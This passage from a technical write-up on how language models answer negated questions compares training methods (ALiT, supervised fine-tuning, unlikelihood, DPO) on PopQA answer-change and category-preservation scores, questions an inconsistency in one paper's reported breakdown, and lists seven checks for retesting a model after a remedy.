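All three also included the drift term. The next table gives the results on new PopQA questions, with the answer change rate on the other five sources in the last column.

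| Method | Answer change | Category preservation | Answer diversity | Answer change, other sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 58.1% | 99.7% | 90.9% | 46.9% |
| ALiT | 96.6% | 99.9% | 86.5% | 85.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 96.8% | 100.0% | 8.0% | 86.5% |
| Unlikelihood | 99.95% | 54.0% | 75.2% | 89.4% |
| DPO | 100.0% | 42.8% | 73.6% | 99.2% |

DPO changed the model's answers most often, but more than half of the new answers were the wrong kind of thing. Multiplying the first two columns gives the share of known facts for which the model switched to an answer of the right kind. This share was 58% before training, 96% after ALiT, 54% after unlikelihood training and 43% after DPO. On PopQA, the model did worse after unlikelihood training or DPO than before training.

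Supervised fine-tuning failed in another way, with one stock answer making up about 92% of the model's replies in a typical category. This works unless the question rules out that answer. On questions whose original answer was also the model's most frequent reply to negated questions, fine-tuning lowered the answer change rate from 34.2% to 18.8%. ALiT raised it only to 40.2%, so the weakness remained.

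That last comparison is hard to reconcile with the main results. Yoon and colleagues give ALiT's answer change rate as 40.2% for those questions and 67.1% for all the others, but the overall rates are 96.6% and 85.0%. An average cannot be higher than both of the rates it combines, so the breakdown must weight the sources very differently or contain an error. The exact size of ALiT's gain is uncertain until that is explained.

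Training did little harm to other abilities. Gemma's average on four general tests fell from 78.0% to 77.7% with ALiT and to 77.0% with supervised fine-tuning. Its accuracy on affirmative questions barely changed.

None of these scores measures whether the new answers were true. This is a bigger concern for commonsense questions because most have several affirmative answers. The other five sources used the same four wordings of negation as the training data, so the 85.0% shows that ALiT carries over to new subjects but doesn't measure whether it carries over to new wordings.

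### Retesting after a remedy

A tester should run the same questions before and after applying the remedy, with the same answer format and reasoning setting. The questions should cover several different risks.

1. **New relations.** If the prompt examples or training data used what things can do, test where things are located. Keep the heads separate too, so that the model cannot reuse answers about lions.
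2. **New wordings of negation.** If the remedy used "not", try "unable to" and "by no means", and report each separately. The difference can be extreme. On the probability questions of Hasan and colleagues, Gemma 4 12B scored 77.6% with "incorrect" or "invalid" and 13.7% with "not correct" or "not valid".
3. **Unchanged affirmative accuracy.** Count the affirmative questions that the model newly gets right and those it newly gets wrong. With 500 questions, 20 gains and 30 losses amount to a two-point drop that could easily be chance. With 2,000 questions, 80 gains and 120 losses would be a clear sign of harm.
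4. **A "not" that should leave the answer alone.** "What can a bird that is not injured do?" still has "fly" as a good answer. A model that now avoids "fly" has learned to react to the word "not" rather than to what it negates.
5. **The model's new favourite answers.** Find the most frequent replies to negated questions again after the remedy, since training can change them. Then include questions for which those replies are wrong.
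6. **True answers.** People should check a sample of the changed answers against a list of common affirmative answers. Matching an existing answer key is not enough, because fine-tuning can also teach a model to reproduce the key's mistakes, as probably happened with the NEITHER/NOR questions.
7. **A control for the remedy.** Compare a warning with a neutral sentence of the same length, and training data with the same data under random labels.
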